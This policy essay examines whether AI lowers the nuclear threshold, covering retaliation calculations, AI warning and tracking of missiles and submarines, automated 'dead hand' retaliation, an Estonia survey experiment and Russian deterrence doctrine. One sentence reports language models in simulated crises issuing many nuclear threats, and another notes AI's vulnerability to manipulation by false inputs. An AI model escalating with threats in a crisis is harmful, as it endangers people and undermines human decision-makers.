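People who doubt that AI lowers the nuclear threshold usually begin by arguing that software can change how a leader learns about a crisis and who drafts his options, but will not reduce his fear of retaliation. Even if a tired staff officer passes on a nuclear option that a program suggested, the president who reads it still has to consider what the adversary's surviving missiles would do to his own country.

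### The effect of retaliation

In the simple model of the decision, the threshold is *S*/*A*, the loss from striking first divided by the loss from suffering an attack. Let *A* be 100 again, and suppose the adversary has hidden so many of its weapons that retaliation would cause a loss of 90. Moral and political losses add another 30, so *S* is 120 and the threshold is 1.2. Striking first is then worse than waiting, even if an attack is certain.

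Retaliation on this scale would also limit the harm if AI made killing impersonal or weakened the taboo. The moral and political penalty for striking could fall from 30 to 10 before the threshold came down to 1, which is certainty of an attack. If the penalty fell to zero, the threshold would be 0.9, so the leader would still have to be 90 per cent sure. If the adversary's retaliation counted for only 50, the same fall from 30 to zero would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. Impersonal killing and a weaker taboo are therefore most dangerous when the adversary cannot retaliate heavily.

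Fear of retaliation does much less to prevent a launch in response to a false alarm. A leader who believes hundreds of missiles are already on their way expects his country to be devastated whatever he does, so the threat of retaliation gives him little reason to hold back. In that case, preventing a mistaken launch depends on the quality of the warning and his willingness to wait.

### Better warning and a wider choice

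Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that software that recognised a launch sooner could give a leader time to reason carefully instead of making a snap judgement. Earlier recognition would gain a few minutes at most during a missile attack, so the larger benefit would probably come from fewer false alarms.

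Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system produces ten serious false alarms over its lifetime, and officers have a 99 per cent chance of recognising each one. The chance that they mistake at least one for a real attack is about 10 per cent. If AI prevents eight of the ten, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. But if the officers come to trust the improved system and recognise a false alarm only 95 per cent of the time, the chance rises back to about 10 per cent and the benefit is lost.

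Horowitz expects this kind of trust to change as people gain experience. Users often trust a new technology more than it deserves, and automation bias is most dangerous at this stage. After some disappointments they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. He cites Union generals in the American Civil War as an example of this "trust gap", because they preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading and repeating ones. Officers in a trust gap might ignore a good program that correctly identified an alarm as false. Eventually, expectations should match performance. Horowitz presents this as a conceptual model and puts no dates on the stages, so a government cannot use it to determine how far its officers should trust a particular system today.

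Ford argues for using AI to give a president more options because, in a missile attack today, the president would have to choose hurriedly from a short menu. The argument is weaker in a crisis that lasts for days, because the president would then have experienced advisers and a staff who can write new plans, and the software would have to improve on their work.

More options could also make nuclear use more likely. Imagine a president who faces the threshold of 1.2 because his only plan would kill millions of people. Software then designs a strike on a few remote bases. He expects it to prevent the attack, to reduce the moral and political cost to 10, and to provoke retaliation costing only 60. *S* is now 70 and the threshold is 0.7. The new strike would kill far fewer people, but he has become willing to order it. American strategists had a similar argument in the 1970s. Defense Secretary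 James Schlesinger wanted smaller nuclear options to make deterrence more believable, and critics replied that they would make a nuclear war easier to start.

### Whether using AI is itself provocative

The sceptics can also cite Kunertova (2026), who finds in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that the offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. She concludes that escalation depends on which targets an attacker chooses, how much it destroys and how many people it kills. If drones wreck an air base, for example, the government that owns it will presumably care more about the damage than about how the drones found the base.

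The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The study began with a search of public documents and interviews with experts. Policy specialists and scholars then tested the resulting assumptions at a closed workshop in Washington, and the study ended with scenarios of future wars.

Workshop participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, and ranked responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. When asked about a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, they considered it highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO, even to repel an attack over its own territory.

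This is expert opinion about a hypothetical attack. Because participants ranked responses to only one AI-enabled attack, the rankings cannot separate the effects of the AI and the damage. Separating them would require asking some participants about an identical attack by drones with human pilots. But the conclusion is plausible, and it fits Lin-Greenberg's war games, in which teams recommended a strike after losing a crew but not after losing a drone.

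Kunertova's finding is mainly about AI in weapons, so it does little to answer the worry about AI advice. She also thinks the speed and opacity of AI make misperception and miscalculation more likely. As military systems become more complex, for instance, it gets harder to tell a malfunction from foreign interference. A leader might respond sensibly to the damage he sees and still be wrong about whether an enemy caused it.

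### Confidence in second-strike forces

Calculations about retaliation depend on the adversary's second-strike capability. Horowitz's main thesis is that the more confident nuclear-armed states are that their own forces could retaliate after an attack, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

A leader who is sure that his submarines will survive can wait, so he gains little from automation that saves a few minutes but might fail. Speed is much more valuable to a leader who expects to lose his weapons or his life in the first hour. Horowitz adds that leaders like to keep control over escalation and that armed forces want weapons that work, so both have reasons to distrust software that nobody can fully test.

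Horowitz's examples fit his thesis reasonably well. In 2016, while the United States was developing the B-21 bomber, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew on board, particularly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. Russia has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years, though outsiders dispute how close it is to deployment. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation than countries with more secure forces. Autocrats may also want automation because they fear their own officers would disobey.

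Russia is an awkward example, though, because its large arsenal includes submarines and mobile missiles. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to its conventional weakness, which makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is a different motive from doubt about whether it could retaliate. He calls the relationship an empirical question and says there is not yet enough evidence to settle it.

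The thesis is also less reassuring about decision support than about automated launch. A government with secure submarines might see no harm in using AI planning tools throughout its conventional headquarters, where Ford expects the greater danger. If AI helped an adversary find the submarines, it could undermine the confidence on which the thesis depends.

### Finding missiles and submarines

If AI tracking convinced a leader that a first strike could destroy most of the adversary's weapons, cutting the expected retaliation from 50 to 20, his threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The adversary would then have more reason to launch early.

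The case that AI could expose nuclear forces to attack is strongest for forces on land. Drones can watch an area for long periods, and software can combine their video with satellite images and other intelligence fast enough to follow a mobile missile launcher almost continuously. Accurate conventional weapons could then destroy it. Russia and China rely heavily on mobile missiles, whose launchers can drive across country and shelter in tunnels.

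But Horowitz points out that an attacker has to track all the launchers at once, send their positions to his forces and hit them before they move. If a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacker's information is half an hour old, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but the defender would also use decoys and camouflage. American forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991.

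An attacker also needs to destroy nearly all of an adversary's launchers, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. If the adversary has 100 launchers and each strike independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, about five launchers survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is only 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, at least one launcher would survive about two times in three. Very good tracking may therefore still leave the expected retaliation high.

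At sea, sensors placed in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to patrol. The US Office of Naval Research has run a programme, Task Force Ocean, to collect data on the oceans and train software to outperform people at tracking. AI could also help a navy decide where to search, and help it react faster when it finds something.

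A submarine detected in a passage can still be lost afterwards. At 5 knots, it could be more than 200 kilometres away a day later, and in open water the search area would be larger than England. Underwater drones that tried to follow it would have to be quiet, carry enough power for long voyages and send messages through water, which blocks most radio signals. Horowitz concludes that tracking even British or Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would need to improve as well as AI.

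It is also unclear who would gain if submarines became easier to find. American missile submarines hide in the open ocean, and Britain depends on submarines for its whole nuclear deterrent, so Ford regards "transparent" oceans as an enormous danger to the West. But Russia and China keep their submarines in protected areas near home, and these smaller areas might become transparent sooner. Their mobile missiles on land would also be more exposed to surveillance. Either side would still have to sink the submarines it found.

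An attacker could also try to prevent retaliation by attacking the communications that carry the order. According to Ford, the American Joint Chiefs created a unit in 1982–83 that explored jamming Soviet networks and inserting false signals into them, as part of a plan against Soviet missile submarines. He thinks AI might make such attacks more practical. Defenders would use AI to detect them, but a false alarm could persuade a leader to use his weapons for fear of losing control of them, and a missed attack could leave him unable to retaliate.

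The public evidence suggests that AI will make hidden forces somewhat easier to find but will not soon make them all vulnerable. That may not reassure a government that cannot see what its rival's software can do. Such a government might keep more missiles on alert, let commanders launch without further orders, or automate retaliation.

### Retaliation by machine

Once an attack has destroyed a country, nuclear retaliation saves nobody there and may provoke a second attack on the survivors. An adversary might therefore hope that the surviving leaders would not retaliate, which weakens the threat. A machine that retaliated without further orders would remove that hope, because it would carry out its instructions even if retaliating no longer made sense.

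Deterrence theorists call this tying one's hands. They usually illustrate it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other can see that he must swerve himself to avoid a crash.

Accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system disagree about how automatic it was. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), officials first had to activate the system, and its sensors then looked for the radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion would cause. An official in a protected bunker still decided whether to launch. In other accounts, the system also fired rockets that transmitted the launch order to surviving forces. Ford describes Perimeter as a "killer nuclear robot" that would launch the remaining arsenal by itself. The account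 in which an official made the decision has better support, because Horowitz draws on interviews with former Soviet insiders, but he also notes a dispute about whether Moscow ever fully deployed the system.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait during an ambiguous warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The Soviet government kept the system secret during the Cold War, so its main purpose can hardly have been to frighten Washington. In this respect, Perimeter offers some support for the view that automation can keep the threshold high. The risk is that its sensors and communications might fail together without an attack, for example after an accident at a nuclear site.

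In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own "dead hand". As Schwartz and Horowitz explain, they feared that an attack could kill American leaders before they could order retaliation. Faster and stealthier missiles have strengthened that fear by shortening warning times. American submarines would survive such an attack, so the problem is getting an order to them. A president can also deal with that problem by giving human commanders authority in advance, as Eisenhower did in the 1950s. Doing so risks unauthorised use, but a commander can at least doubt a false report.

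A further objection is that AI may be unreliable. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that engineers have found it very hard to build AI that an adversary cannot manipulate with false inputs. An adviser with this flaw might mislead a president, but a dead hand could start a war without the president's involvement.

### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find an automated threat more believable. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In this scenario, Vladimir Putin had publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

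In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he had announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

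| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800, September 2023 | About 1,060, February 2024 | 117, October 2024 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower with automation | Lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower with automation |
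| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. But overall support for crossing it was between 42 and 47 per cent in both groups.

The first survey stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the second survey to make the test harder. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

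The result for the MPs is the hardest to explain. The theory holds that automation works by making a threat more credible, yet the MPs considered both threats equally credible and were still more willing to back down from the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. Those who read both versions may have guessed what the researchers were testing. The sample was also small, and the 9-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs.

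In a real crisis, the target would also have to decide whether the machine existed. Participants in all three studies read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. But no government would show an enemy the source code, and a leader could falsely claim to have automated his forces. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a partly believed claim could work. Their experiment did not vary the participants' certainty, so this remains untested.

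### Why credibility also helps an aggressor

Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, whereas the trigger in the Estonia scenario was NATO aircraft coming to the aid of an ally. Much the same machine could serve either purpose, because the leader chooses the trigger. If he chooses a nuclear attack on his own country, he threatens only a state that has already started a nuclear war. But he could also invade a neighbour, set the machine to respond to anyone who helps that neighbour, and use this equally credible threat to keep what he has taken.

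The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear threats rarely achieve much beyond self-defence, because targets do not believe that anyone would start a nuclear war for a limited gain. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held territory near Kargil, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would stop India from responding, but India fought back. Automation would make such threats more believable, because the target could no longer count on the aggressor's good sense.

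An automated threat also fixes the nuclear threshold in advance. In the Estonia scenario, Putin sets it extremely low, at a radar reading that a conventional air raid might produce, and bets that nobody will test it. Language models in simulated crises also made many more nuclear threats than nuclear attacks, but those were ordinary threats that a player could drop, while an automated threat is designed to be irrevocable.

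Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection, along with a treaty against automated launch. Secure forces would give a frightened state less reason to build a dead hand but, as the researchers partly acknowledge, would do less to stop an aggressor. Some of the MPs in the experiment backed down even though Britain has nuclear-armed submarines.

### Russian and Western ideas of deterrence

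The argument that fear of retaliation will keep the threshold high depends on both sides understanding deterrence in much the same way. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, doubts that they do. Western writers usually use "deterrence" to mean a threat to respond if the adversary acts. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it includes early action to prevent the adversary from acting at all. Russian doctrine combines nuclear and conventional forces, information operations and diplomacy for this purpose, in peacetime as well as in war. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy is also meant to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

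Suppose Russia puts some missiles on alert early in a crisis to discourage NATO from intervening, and would do so whether or not it was planning an attack. If the developers of a NATO analyst's software misunderstood this practice and assumed that such an alert was three times as likely when Russia was planning an attack as when it was not, the software could raise his estimate of the probability of an attack from 60 to 82 per cent. This could happen even if the software detected every missile correctly.

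Russia could also use the same kind of tool for "reflexive control", which Zatsepina describes as shaping the information an opponent receives so that he chooses what Russia wants. A program that models Western leaders might help a Russian staff avoid provoking them or work out which signals would frighten them into concessions. In 2021, experts from a Russian Defence Ministry research centre called for AI to support decisions on using strategic nuclear forces, with officials keeping the final say. That shows interest in such tools, but Zatsepina does not claim that Russia has put them into service.

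Her argument is based on doctrine, speeches and other scholars' work, so it is better evidence of how Russian officials and strategists describe deterrence than of what they would do. The contrast can also be exaggerated. In October 1973 the United States raised its forces' alert level to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East, which looks a lot like early action to restrain an opponent. Developers of a warning tool could allow for the uncertainty by having it assess each Russian move under both interpretations. A president would then see when the 82 per cent estimate depended on a particular theory of Russian behaviour.
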